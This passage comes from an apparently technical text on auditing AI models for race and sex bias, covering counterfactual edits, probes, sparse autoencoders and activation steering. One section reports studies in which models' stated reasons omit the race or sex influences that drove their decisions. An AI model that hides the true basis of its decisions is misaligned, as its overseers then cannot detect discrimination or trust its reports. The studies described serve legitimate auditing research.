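A photograph has no name to replace, so the visual version of a matched pair requires changing the face. An image generator converts a list of numbers, $z$, into a picture, $G(z)$. Researchers look for a direction $v$ in the space of these numbers along which faces change from typically male to typically female. If $f$ is the score of the classifier under test, the effect of the edit is

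$$f(G(z+v)) - f(G(z))$$

Denton and colleagues used edited images in 2019 to test a classifier that detects smiles. If an edit changes a person's apparent sex but not their expression, the classifier's score should stay the same.

Generators learn from photographs in which attributes occur together. If the women in those photographs more often have long hair and wear make-up, an edit towards "female" will probably add both. Suppose this edit lowers a man's score for "doctor" by 0.20, and lengthening his hair alone lowers it by 0.15. Most of the effect then comes from hair. Whether this counts as an effect of sex depends on the purpose of the test. A classifier that lowers the "doctor" score for long hair will mislabel female doctors as nurses more often, but it will do the same to male doctors with long hair.

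In 2020, Balakrishnan and colleagues tested software that guesses a person's sex. They generated sets of faces that varied in several attributes and asked people to label them. Comparing error rates on real photographs had suggested biases by sex and skin colour, but the experiment with generated faces pointed to sex, hair length, age and facial hair.

Yu and colleagues used a text-to-image model to add portraits to some of their résumés, with prompts that specified age, race, sex, formal clothes and a white background. In 8 of 20 comparisons, the direct effect of race or sex on the score was noticeably larger when the résumé had a photo. The researchers acknowledge that the portraits may also differ in hairstyle or glasses. These differences matter most if they correlate with race or sex. If the image generator gave glasses to more men than women, for example, a preference for glasses would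 look like a preference for men.

### Whether a model's stated reasons reveal the bias

A language model can explain its decision, often by writing out its reasoning before it answers. If the explanation mentioned race whenever race affected the decision, an auditor could detect that effect by reading it.

An early test by Turpin and colleagues (2023) found that a model's explanation can leave out the influence of characteristics such as race or sex on its answer. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) describes the test. The model reads about two people who differ in such a characteristic and must choose between them, although the text does not settle the question. The text also says what each person was doing, which is weak evidence for one answer or the other. Models sometimes chose according to a stereotype and then cited the weak evidence as their reason.

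Matton and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse. Candidate A was an intelligent and compassionate man of 54. Candidate B was a woman of 26 who enjoyed helping people and was good at solving problems. Over 100 runs, the model chose B 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the candidates' sexes and changed nothing else, it chose B only 30% of the time. The rate would have stayed near 74% if sex had been irrelevant. The model's explanations cited skills, character and age, but never sex.

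For each fact in a question, Matton and colleagues compare how much changing the fact alters a model's answers with how often the model's explanations cite it. The correlation between these two measures is close to 1 if the explanations mention the facts that affect the answers and omit the rest. On 30 questions about social stereotypes, the correlation was 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o, with wide margins of error.

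GPT-3.5 had the best score, but its explanations hid social bias more often than GPT-4o's did. GPT-4o's explanations more often hid a different influence. One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asked which was incompetent. GPT-4o declined to choose and gave the question's ambiguity as its reason. When the researchers removed the information about wealth, the question was just as ambiguous, but GPT-4o frequently picked one of the men. Mentioning wealth had apparently made it more cautious, and its explanations omitted this. A single honesty score would not distinguish this omission from hidden discrimination.

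Karvonen and Marks looked for the same problem in hiring. In cases where the models' decisions showed a clear bias, they searched the models' written reasoning for words about race and sex and had GPT-4o review it. Neither method found any mention of race or sex as a reason. They then examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's name and pronouns, and again found no such mention.

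In one of these cases, the model accepted Tamika Williams and rejected Todd Baker, who had the same résumé. It noted for both that the candidate's experience was mostly in government or the military. It wrote that "the core IT skills are transferable" for Williams, but cited the same background as a reason to doubt that Baker belonged in the top tier. Either explanation would seem reasonable to someone who saw only one of them.

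One pair is weak evidence, because a model that samples its answers can give different decisions for the same résumé. The evidence of bias comes from the whole set, in which Claude selected Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often. The explanations in the 63 cases did not reveal this pattern, though race or sex may not have caused every change.

### Searching for influences that models do not mention

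Most of these tests start with a list of suspected characteristics. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for such characteristics. One language model reads a sample of applications and proposes facts that might affect decisions. For each fact, it then writes two versions of many applications, one with the fact and one without. The researchers report a hidden bias if the fact significantly changes the tested model's decisions and appears in that model's stated reasons in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

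Researchers applied the method to seven models that judged job candidates, loan applications and university applicants. In the loan task, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12% of the cases where the decision changed. All the hidden biases by sex favoured women, and all those by race or ethnicity favoured minorities. The search also found influences that the researchers had not proposed, such as a preference for Spanish speakers for a job that did not require Spanish.

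For about a third of the reported biases, the 95% confidence interval included zero, so some individual findings are uncertain. The overall pattern is more convincing because the direction was consistent. The edited applications may also have differed in unintended ways, although an automatic check removed 42% of the proposed facts for this reason. In a separate test with biases that the researchers had planted, the method detected 85% of those that the model had instructions to hide.

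Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned race and sex much more often than the other models. It brought up one fact related to race in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. Mentioning these facts more often does not make Grok fairer. In university admissions, it sometimes counted an applicant's background in their favour. In lending, it noted such facts and called them irrelevant, which the method also counts as a mention. Because the method drops any fact that a model mentions often, it does not test whether Grok ignored the facts it dismissed.

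Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, also found that bias in a model's reasoning was only loosely related to bias in its answers. Across five models and 11 kinds of bias, the correlation was mostly below 0.6. Biased remarks in a model's reasoning are therefore an unreliable guide to whether its decisions are biased.

Telling a model to ignore an influence may make its explanations less informative. Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, added hints to factual questions, such as a remark that the user liked one of the answers. When a hint changed the answer, Qwen3.5-9B acknowledged it about 23% of the time and Gemma 4 12B about 12% of the time. When the models were told to disregard the user's opinion, these figures fell to 2% and 0%. The hiring prompts that told models not to discriminate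 may have had a similar effect, although the hints in this study did not concern race or sex.

Luo and colleagues propose making a model decide again using only the facts cited in its explanation. A second model first deletes all the other facts. If the explanation for rejecting a candidate doesn't mention her name, for example, the second model removes it before the new decision. This works only if the second model identifies the cited facts correctly and removes all traces of the others. The method also leaves in any proxy that the explanation cites. If the explanation lists a candidate's college as a strength, the new decision can still depend on what the college reveals about her race.

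## Whether a model encodes a protected characteristic

A language model can infer a candidate's race from her college without mentioning race in its stated reasons. Someone with access to the model's activations can look for that information directly, usually with a probe, a concept direction or a sparse autoencoder. For each method, researchers first run the model on many texts about people whose group they know and save the activations from one layer.

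### Probes and concept directions

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from activations. It is separate from the model under study, as Belinkov (2021) explains in *Probing Classifiers*. Researchers first train the model for its own task, and then train the probe on activations that the finished model produces. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and turns the sum into a probability with the sigmoid function:

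$$p(\text{woman} \mid h) = \sigma(w\cdot h + b)$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations. Training chooses the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ so that the probabilities fit the known labels.

Suppose one layer of a lender's model has only two activations, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and a probe trained on four applicants has $w = (2, 0)$ and $b = -4$.

| Applicant | Activations $(h_1, h_2)$ | $2h_1 - 4$ | Probability of "woman" |
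|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | (3, 1) | 2 | 88% |
| Beth | (3, 3) | 2 | 88% |
| Carl | (1, 1) | −2 | 12% |
| Dan | (1, 3) | −2 | 12% |

The probe classifies all four applicants correctly. For a new applicant with activations (2.5, 4), it gives a probability of 73%. Researchers report accuracy on new people because a probe can classify its training examples correctly just by memorising them.

A concept direction is even simpler. In its most basic form, it is the average activations of one group minus those of the other:

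$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{women}} - \bar{h}_{\text{men}} = (3, 2) - (1, 2) = (2, 0)$$

The product $v \cdot h$ measures how far an applicant lies towards the women's side. The probe and the averages give the same direction here, but the two directions can differ if the groups also differ in other ways. For example, if $h_2$ recorded income and the women in the sample earned less, their average might be (3, 1.5). The direction calculated from the averages would then be (2, −0.5), which mixes sex with income.

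Directions for race can be just as mixed. In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) trained probes for race and ethnicity on three language models. The probes were about 75% accurate on a set of toxic statements about minorities. The researchers also listed the words that each direction made more likely. In hospital notes that hinted at race only through a language or country, the words for white patients included "Russian" and "Moscow". Presumably many of these patients came from Russia or spoke Russian. A probe like this could be accurate on such notes but fail on notes about other white patients.

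### Checking that the probe has not learned the answer by itself

A large enough probe can memorise which names are typical of Black Americans, such as Lakisha. It can then predict race by identifying the name from the activations, so its success does not show that the model itself groups names by race.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for this problem. They trained probes to label each word in English text with one of 45 parts of speech, such as noun or verb. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. Since the labels follow no rule, a probe can learn them only by memorising words. The gap between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

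$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A linear probe and a probe with an extra layer scored almost the same on the real task, at 97.2% and 97.3%, so that task alone would have made them look equally good. On the control task, the linear probe scored 71.2% and the probe with an extra layer scored 92.8%. Selectivity, the real-task score minus the control-task score, was therefore 26.0 for the linear probe and 4.5 for the other.

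To adapt the check to race, an auditor could assign each first name to a random group and train the same kind of probe on these false groups. If the original probe scored 95% on the real groups and the new one scored 90% on the false groups, memorised names could explain most of the original probe's success. Belinkov notes that control tasks are harder to design for whole documents. Unlike a first name, a whole résumé rarely recurs across applications.

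Control tasks can also be too strict. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74% on a control task, although the paper's other tests suggested that it learned less by itself than rival probes. A model's activations may also help a probe with a random task, for example by making words easy to tell apart.

### Encoding without use

Even a perfectly selective probe cannot show that a model's decisions depend on what the probe detects. Two lenders' models could both produce the activations in the table above but use them differently. One model approves applicants with $h_2$ above 2, so it accepts Beth and Dan. The other approves applicants with $h_1$ below 2, so it accepts both men and rejects both women. The probe gives the same results for both models because they differ only after the probed layer.

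Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, deliberately created networks that encode a property without using it. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and trained some of them only on past-tense sentences, so that tense could not help with the task. Probes still recovered tense from the activations of one such network with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for the same kind of network trained on mixed tenses and 50% for guessing.

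Much of this information came from the word embeddings, lists of numbers that represented each word before training began. When the researchers started from random numbers instead, accuracy on tense fell to between 60% and 63%. A hiring model built on a language model may likewise carry over information about sex that its rankings never use. The X-ray networks in which Banerjee and colleagues found race encoded may not use that information either.

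Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, found a similar mismatch when Mistral-7B, a language model, predicted how different groups of Americans answer survey questions. The model contained information about the groups that barely affected its predictions. In one small component, the distances between groups resembled the differences between their real answers, and a probe on that component came 21% to 31% closer to the real answers than the model's own predictions did. Yet replacing the whole identity in the prompt, such as a Democrat aged 18 to 29, moved the predictions by less than 2% of their error.

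### Sparse autoencoders and a feature for Black patients

To use a probe, researchers have to decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder instead breaks activations down into thousands of features, and people try to name them afterwards. These are patterns of activations, unlike input features such as income or postcode. A typical version calculates

$$z = \max(0,\ Wh + b), \qquad \hat{h} = W'z + b'$$

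where $z$ lists the strength of each feature and $\hat{h}$ is an attempt to reconstruct the original activations. Training minimises

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

so the autoencoder has to reconstruct the activations accurately while keeping most features at zero.

Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, applied this method to Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They used the notes doctors write when a patient leaves hospital, about patients who described themselves as Black or white. Only 4.3% of the notes mentioned race. The researchers recorded each feature's highest value in each note and trained a probe to predict race from these values, with a penalty that favoured using few features.

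In both models, the feature with the largest weight responded to mentions of African-American ethnicity. That feature alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one. Ahsan and Wallace call this a strong correlation, but an AUC of 0.63 means the feature would rank a white patient's note above a Black patient's more than a third of the time.

The feature also responded to early labour and high blood pressure in pregnancy, which are more common among Black patients. More worryingly, it responded to cocaine use, incarceration, gunshot wounds and altercations with the police. The researchers found a similar feature in gpt-oss-20b, a model from OpenAI.

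Feature descriptions can mislead. A public catalogue described one feature as about vehicle repairs, but in hospital notes it responded to replacement heart valves. Ahsan and Wallace therefore had another language model write new descriptions based on the medical texts that activated each feature.

The researchers then strengthened the feature for Black patients while the models assessed whether the patient in each of about 500 hospital stays might become belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Strengthening a feature for white patients changed the share by −1 and +9 points, respectively. The models had to state the patient's race first, but none of their explanations mentioned race.

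Ahsan and Wallace describe this as changing only the patient's race. However, the same feature responds to gunshot wounds and incarceration, so strengthening it may have suggested violence as well as race, and the experiment cannot separate the two. The comparison with white patients is also imperfect because the researchers took the features for white patients from later layers. They did this because the ones they found in the middle layers also responded to phrases such as "white blood cell".

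### Removing the feature or asking the model to be fair

If a feature carries a harmful association, setting it to zero might remove the bias. Ahsan and Wallace compared this method with telling the models to avoid stereotypes. In a simple test, they asked the models to invent patients with a given condition and counted how many were Black.

| Condition | Model | No correction | Instruction | Feature set to zero |
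|---|---|---|---|---|
| History of cocaine abuse | 2 billion | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 2 billion | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 9 billion | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Removing the feature lowered the share of Black patients by 34 percentage points on average, and the instruction lowered it by 18. The paper treats lower shares as better, but the right share is above zero, particularly for the two conditions that are more common among Black patients.

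The researchers next used real notes and written case descriptions that differed only in signs of the patient's race. The models judged whether a patient was at risk of one of the three conditions or should receive pain medication. Race made a statistically significant difference in all five combinations of model and task. The largest difference was for fibroids, at 0.51 on the log-odds scale. If a white patient had a 50% chance of a "yes", a Black patient with the same note would have a 62% chance.

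This time the instruction worked better, significantly reducing the racial difference in four of the five cases, though for cocaine abuse it overcorrected and made the model more likely to link the condition to white patients. Setting every race-related feature to zero (seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger) reduced the difference by 0.05 for fibroids and 0.03 for high blood pressure, but had no effect in the other three cases. Removing such features from five layers at once did not help much either.

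An auditor who measured only how much these features affected the answers would have concluded that race hardly mattered, although the matched notes showed that it did. Ahsan and Wallace suspect that in realistic tasks, information about race is spread across many features and mixed with medical concepts. An auditor would then have to work out whether a medical feature is a proxy for race, which is the kind of question the autoencoder was supposed to answer. The results come from small models and, apart from the pain cases, from the records of one hospital.

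### Why a failed search proves little

A search can fail because the method can't detect the form in which the model encodes the information. Suppose two activations are each 1 or −1, and an applicant is a woman exactly when they are equal. Women have activations (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and men have (1, −1) or (−1, 1). If the four combinations are equally common, both groups average (0, 0), so there is no concept direction to find. A linear probe can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly, while a probe with an extra layer can classify all four.

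Schröder, Vaquet and Hammer (2026), in *Linearity of Sensitive Concepts in Language Models*, tested whether nonlinear encoding explains why concept methods often miss sensitive attributes. They compared linear and nonlinear classifiers on eight datasets and a wide range of language models. The linear classifiers did slightly better overall, so nonlinear encoding is not the usual reason these methods fail. Exceptions included one small Llama model and the largest dataset.

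The choice of data mattered much more. Schröder and colleagues used a score on which 1 is perfect and guessing gets about the group's share of the examples. For Llama models, linear classifiers scored 1.00 for sex in short biographies but averaged 0.22 for groups mentioned in a collection of offensive posts. In the biographies, the labels came from pronouns, which are easy to detect. In the posts, paid annotators labelled a group only if the post attacked it, so a classifier that recognised a harmless mention would be marked wrong. The researchers think inconsistent labels partly explain the low score.

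Many classifiers for African American English in tweets failed to train, and those based on OpenAI's models did no better than guessing. The researchers suggest that information about dialect may be lost before the last layer, the only one they examined. Sparse autoencoders can also miss information. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), a study of mortgage decisions, used them and found no features for race, although steering had shown that information about race affected the decisions.

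### Measuring bias from the positions of concepts

Gao, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets*, propose a method called BiasLens that needs no applications, patients or labelled decisions. It calculates a vector for each concept, such as "doctor", in three steps:

1. GPT-4o writes 150 sentences about the concept. At each layer, the method finds a concept direction as TCAV does, with random text for comparison.
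2. The model reads a neutral sentence. The method pushes the activations along the concept direction at every layer until the classifiers are 99.9% sure that the concept is present.
3. A sparse autoencoder converts the final activations from before and after the push into features. The difference between the two sets, after scaling, is the concept's vector $C$.

The bias score compares the angles between these vectors:

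$$S = \big|\cos(C_{\text{doctor}}, C_{\text{male}}) - \cos(C_{\text{doctor}}, C_{\text{female}})\big|$$

If the cosines are 0.60 and 0.45, the score is 0.15. The formula takes the absolute value, so the score would be the same if "doctor" were closer to "female" by the same amount.

The paper reports that BiasLens agrees strongly with established tests of bias, but the results were uneven. On both Gemma 2 models, BiasLens had a correlation of 0.94 with one measure of differences in accuracy. Its correlation with a measure based on equality of opportunity was 0.14 on the smaller Gemma model, 0.89 on the larger one and −0.94 on Llama 3.1. Each of these figures is based on only six topics in reviews, such as food and service, none of which concerns race or sex. The paper also tests bias about sex and occupations, but there it compares BiasLens with measures of sentence similarity and word probabilities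 rather than with decisions about people.

A low score for race on a medical concept may not mean that race is irrelevant to a model's decisions. For "pain" in the smaller Gemma model, the score for white versus Black was 0.0008, far below the 0.117 for male versus female. Yet when Ahsan and Wallace tested a version of the same model that Google had trained to follow instructions, it was significantly more likely to give pain medication to Black patients than to white ones.

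In *Mechanistic Interpretability with SAEs*, Simbeck and Mahran (2025) counted the features that religions share with violence in five language models. They compared the features most active for sentences such as "This is a mosque" with those most active for words such as "terrorist". In the smallest Gemma model, Islam shared 45 features with violence, and the other four religions shared 36 or 37 each. They then divided each count by the average for all five religions and multiplied by 100, which gave Islam a score of 117.

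Islam had the highest score in every model, though sometimes by a small margin. In Llama 3.1 it shared 12 features with violence, compared with 10 or 11 for the other religions. Some of the counts are also hard to reconcile. For one model, the paper reports 18 distinct features for all the religious sentences but 22 that Islam alone shares with violence.

A second test searched the texts that most strongly activated each religion's features for words about crime. Islam had the highest share of matching texts in the three Gemma models, while Hinduism had the highest in GPT-2 and Llama 3.1. In Llama, the shares were 4.4% for Hinduism and 3.2% for Islam. The word list included "attack" and "radical", which have innocent uses, and the search would also count a text that condemned violence against Muslims. The study did not test whether any model treated Muslims or Hindus differently.

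### Whether a stereotype inside a model is a harm

Suppose a model links Muslims with violence internally but makes the same decisions about Muslims as it would about anyone else. Fairness through awareness and counterfactual fairness both apply to decisions, so the model violates neither. No applicant has lost anything because of the association, and the model has not shown anyone an insulting sentence.

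Some internal associations are also useful. A hate speech filter has to encode the stereotypes people use, and a model that helps doctors should encode that some conditions are more common in some groups. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the view that implicit associations, in both people and models, can come from statistical patterns in their surroundings rather than from prejudice. That may explain how an association arose, but it would not excuse a hospital for treating a Black patient as dangerous because of that association.

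An association is therefore better treated as a warning. Simbeck and Mahran point out that a content recommendation system could inherit a link between religion and violence without ever producing a biased sentence. A model that behaves well in one test may also behave differently in another, as Karvonen and Marks found when they added company details to their hiring prompts. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (Fuentes and Mueller, 2026) reports that race, gender and social class affected several models' internal estimates of a user's expertise, even where output tests found no gap. Changing these estimates directly could change the models' behaviour, including in a hiring task.

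It is less clear how reliable such warnings are. Most of the evidence comes from older systems built on word embeddings. A standard test of word embeddings checks, for instance, whether words for men lie closer to words about careers than words for women do. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) found no dependable relationship between the results of this test and bias in finished applications, and recommended testing the applications directly.

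Part of the problem was that the two sides of the comparison measured different biases. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis using the same words on both sides. It found moderate to high correlations for systems that work out whom a pronoun refers to, but little or no correlation for systems that detect hate speech. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) also used matching measures and reported that biases in language models can carry over to the tasks people give them.

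An association is most useful for choosing what to test next. A hospital that finds a feature linking Black patients with violence could give its model notes that differ only in the patient's race and ask about the risk of belligerence. It should run the same test even if it finds no such feature. In the 2024 analysis, word embeddings with no measurable association between sex and occupation still led to an accuracy gap of about 0.1 in the pronoun task.

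## Changing a model's activations to test whether it uses a protected characteristic

The two lenders' models in the previous section produced identical activations, so a probe gave the same results for both, although only one based its decisions on sex. We can tell them apart by changing an activation while each model is running. Both models reject Anna. If we change $h_1$, the activation that reveals her sex, from 3 to 1, the model that depends on $h_2$ still rejects her, but the model that depends on $h_1$ approves her. Her application hasn't changed, so the edit must be the reason.

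Real networks spread information about sex or race across thousands of numbers and mix it with other information. The researcher has to decide which numbers to change and by how much, and both choices can greatly affect the result.

### Tracing gender through GPT-2

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applies a method from the study of cause and effect to language models. For example, a drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches that patients treat with aspirin, which affects the disease too. The drug then has a direct effect and an indirect effect, and aspirin is the mediator of the indirect one. In a language model, the input corresponds to the drug, the output corresponds to the disease, and any internal component can be the mediator.

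Vig and colleagues gave GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the words "The nurse said that". The model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change in the ratio:

$$\frac{13.1}{0.14} - 1 \approx 93$$

Two further runs show how much of this passes through a particular component:

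- For the direct effect, the input is "man", but the component keeps the value it had for "nurse".
- For the indirect effect, the input is "nurse", but the component takes the value it has for "man".

A component with a large indirect effect carries information about gender to the output. Researchers can run a model on the same text both with and without a change to its activations, so they do not need the untestable equations that counterfactual fairness requires for people, who cannot be observed under both conditions.

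The small version of GPT-2 has 144 attention heads, components that move information between words. In sentences where a pronoun could refer to either of two workers, changing 10 heads had as much effect as changing all 144. But when Vig and colleagues changed individual neurons one at a time, the effects added up to only 4.0, while changing them all together had an effect of 112.3. An auditor who tested neurons separately could wrongly conclude that gender hardly affected the model's output.

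The total effect does not measure unfairness. "The man said that he" is ordinary English, so a model with no stereotype about nurses, and an original ratio of exactly 1, would still have a total effect of 12.1. The actual original ratio of 0.14 reflects the stereotype. Mediation analysis can locate the components that carry it, but someone still has to judge whether the model should use that information.

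### Moving everyone to the midpoint

If a model's decisions depend on race, removing information about race from its activations should shrink the gap between groups. Karvonen and Marks did this with the hiring models described earlier, in four steps:

1. Run the model on texts that signal group *a* and texts that signal group *b*, and average the activations for each group. Call the averages $r_a$ and $r_b$.
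2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each number by its standard deviation, and rescale the result to length 1. This gives the direction $u$.
3. Find the midpoint between the two groups along that direction: $$m = \tfrac{1}{2}(r_a \cdot u + r_b \cdot u)$$
4. While the model reads an application, shift its activations $h$ to the midpoint and leave everything else alone: $$h' = h - (h \cdot u - m)\,u$$

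They applied the shift for both race and sex, at every layer and every word.

In the example with Anna, the direction is $(1, 0)$. The women's average along it is 3 and the men's is 1, so the midpoint is 2. Anna moves from (3, 1) to (2, 1) and Carl moves from (1, 1) to (2, 1), so no later step can treat them differently. The model that depends on $h_2$ makes the same decisions as before, which confirms that it did not use sex. The model that depends on $h_1$ had approved both men and neither woman. It now rejects everyone, because it approves only applicants whose $h_1$ is below 2. This removes the outcome gap, which shows that the model was using sex.

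If the shift had set $h_1$ to zero instead, that model would have approved everyone. Karvonen and Marks found that setting the value to zero severely damaged Google's Gemma 3 models, which is partly why they chose the midpoint.

In realistic prompts, the correction reduced the gaps in interview rates to below 2.5 percentage points in every case and usually below 1. The directions came from short, artificial texts about decisions such as hiring and lending, but they also worked on real résumés. Directions derived from names even reduced the gap between alumni of different colleges on résumés without names, which suggests that the directions captured more than the spelling of names.

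A smaller gap is weaker evidence if the edit has damaged the model, because a damaged model may respond less to everything. Karvonen and Marks checked for damage with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many academic subjects. The edit lowered scores by 0.10 points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.48 for Gemma 2 27B, 1.11 for Gemma 3 27B and 3.71 for Gemma 3 12B. In prompts that had produced no bias, the edit changed average acceptance rates by at most 1.8%. The evidence that these models used race is therefore strongest for Mistral Small 24B and Gemma 2 27B.

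Removing race from a model's activations does not always make the model fair. Whether it does depends partly on which texts the researcher uses to find the direction for race. In the red car example, suppose a network's activations are race, $A$, and preference for red, $X$. If the researcher compares descriptions that differ only in race, the direction is $A$ alone, and the correction sets $A$ to 0.5 for everyone. The fair model, $2X - 2A$, then becomes $2X - 1$, the same unfair model that averaging over both races produced earlier. The correction does not change the unfair model in the example.

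Now suppose the researcher compares ordinary drivers from each group, who differ by 1 on average in both $A$ and $X$. Without the scaling by standard deviations, the direction is $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$. The driver from the earlier table has activations (0, 0.5) and would have (1, 1.5) in the other group. The correction moves both versions of him to (0.25, 0.75). The fair model still predicts a risk of 1 for both. The unfair model, which predicted 0 and 1.6, now predicts 0.4 for both. The edit makes both models counterfactually fair because, in this example, belonging to group 1 shifts every driver's activations by the same amount.

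### Directions that fail in a new setting

Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, had less success transferring race directions from one task to another. They tested two small models on fictional university and job applicants with names typical of four racial groups. Gemma 2B admitted 62% of applicants with white names and 50% of those with Black names. The differences between groups grew when its prompt included an instruction not to discriminate.

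Rather than comparing averages, they trained a search to find the part of the activations that carries race. The search takes that part from one applicant and inserts it into another applicant's run:

$$H' = P^{\perp} H_{\text{target}} + P\, H_{\text{source}}$$

Here $P$ keeps only the race part and $P^{\perp}$ keeps the rest. With a good choice of $P$, the model makes the decision it would make if the second applicant had the first one's name. For Gemma, this worked up to 85% of the time. The race part had 500 of the 2,048 dimensions, so it may well have contained other information.

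To remove the bias, Nguyen and Tan replaced the part of the model's activations that represents race with its average over all applicants. They measured bias by giving the model the same qualifications with names from each racial group. The bias score is 0 if the decision never depends on the group and 50 if it always favours two groups over the other two.

| Test of Gemma 2B | Bias before | Bias after | Change in acceptance rate (points) |
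|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions | 13.5 | 5.8 | +5.0 |
| Hiring | 8.6 | 5.3 | +2.3 |
| Hiring, with the race part found in admissions | 7.3 | 2.7 | +4.3 |
| Admissions, with the profile as a bulleted list | 9.5 | 3.1 | −37.2 |
| Admissions, with race stated outright | 22.3 | 4.8 | +20.5 |

The last two tests also used the race part found in ordinary admissions prompts. With the bulleted list, bias fell only because Gemma now accepted about 4% of applicants, and a model that rejects everyone gets a perfect bias score. When the prompt stated race outright, replacing the whole layer with its average worked almost as well, with a score of 5.1, so the race part had no special role. The race part transferred even less well in the other model, Llama 3.2 3B.

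Karvonen and Marks knew of these results and deliberately took their directions from unrelated texts as a test. Their method might have worked because they used larger models, used one direction per characteristic instead of 500 dimensions, or edited every layer instead of one. No experiment has distinguished between these explanations. An auditor who takes a race direction from another task and sees no change in decisions has learned little, because the direction may not represent race in the new prompt.

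In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) asked whether stereotypes can be removed from a model without impairing its ability to recognise groups. They had Gemma 2 9B assign racial labels to names and occupations; only the names had right answers. They then switched off the 100 sparse autoencoder features in each layer that most affected the labels for names. Bias in the occupation labels, measured as distance from equal shares for each race, fell by 34.2%, and accuracy on names fell by 2.1%. The equivalent edit for gender reduced bias by 6.1% and slightly improved accuracy.

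The same approach failed on questions about how much education each occupation requires. Bias rose by 75.5% because the model answered "Bachelor" too often. Another way of choosing features raised racial bias by more than 95%. The most influential features responded to formal and technical language rather than to mentions of race. Switching off such a feature may therefore change the racial labels even if the feature doesn't represent race.

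Similar edits can reduce dialect bias, which matters because dialect can act as a proxy for race. Language models often continue text written in African American English as if it were in standard English. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that steering reduced one measure of this tendency by 7% to 21% in six models, though the models still often chose the standard version.

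### A mortgage model with equal approval rates

In most of these studies, researchers began with a visible bias and tried to remove it. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, by Jagdish Tripathy and Marcus Buckmann of the Bank of England, starts with a model that seems fair and tries to make it discriminate.

Researchers wrote 1,500 matched pairs of American mortgage applications. The applicants in each pair had the same credit score, income, loan, county and ratio of loan to property value, but one had a name typical of white Americans and the other a name typical of Black Americans. Gemma 3 12B, acting as a mortgage underwriter, approved or denied each application. It approved 27.27% of the white applicants and 27.13% of the Black ones. Only 22 pairs received different decisions, 12 in favour of the white applicant and 10 in favour of the Black one. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs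 from about half a percentage point in favour of Black applicants to three-quarters of a point in favour of white ones, which is strong evidence against a large bias for this prompt.

For each pair, Tripathy and Buckmann then subtracted the activations for the white name from those for the Black name and averaged the results to get a race vector, $\mu$. Its length grew from close to 0 in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then dropped to about 8 in the last. They conclude that the model amplifies information about race and then suppresses it just before the decision.

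The race vector was about 1% of the size of the activations at both layer 24 and layer 46, so between those layers it grew roughly in proportion to them. The drop at the end could also come from the rescaling that such models usually apply before they produce an output.

The main experiment adds a multiple of the race vector to the activations of one layer:

$$h' = h \pm \alpha \mu$$

The plus sign moves an applicant's activations towards the Black average, and the minus sign moves them towards the white average. Tripathy and Buckmann used values of the multiplier $\alpha$ up to 40 and tested 100 pairs, in which the model had approved 32 white applicants and 31 Black ones.

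| Applicants | Push | Effect on decisions |
|---|---|---|
| White names, approved | Towards the Black average | At $\alpha = 40$, almost all denied in layers 18 to 24 |
| White names, denied | Towards the Black average | Few or none approved |
| Black names, denied | Towards the white average | Few or none approved |
| Black names, approved | Towards the white average | Unclear from the paper |

The small sample is not the main weakness. If all 32 approvals had changed, the true share of approvals that change among similar applicants would very probably be above 90%.

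A bigger problem is that the rows being compared differ in the original decision as well as in race. Tripathy and Buckmann contrast the first row with the third and call the result a bias in one direction. But a large push might disrupt the calculation and make the model default to denial, which was its answer in almost three-quarters of cases. The fourth row would help to settle this. If approved Black applicants were also denied after a push towards the white average, the cause would be disruption and not a penalty for being Black. The paper includes this test in its plan, but its text describes the result as if those applicants had originally been denied.

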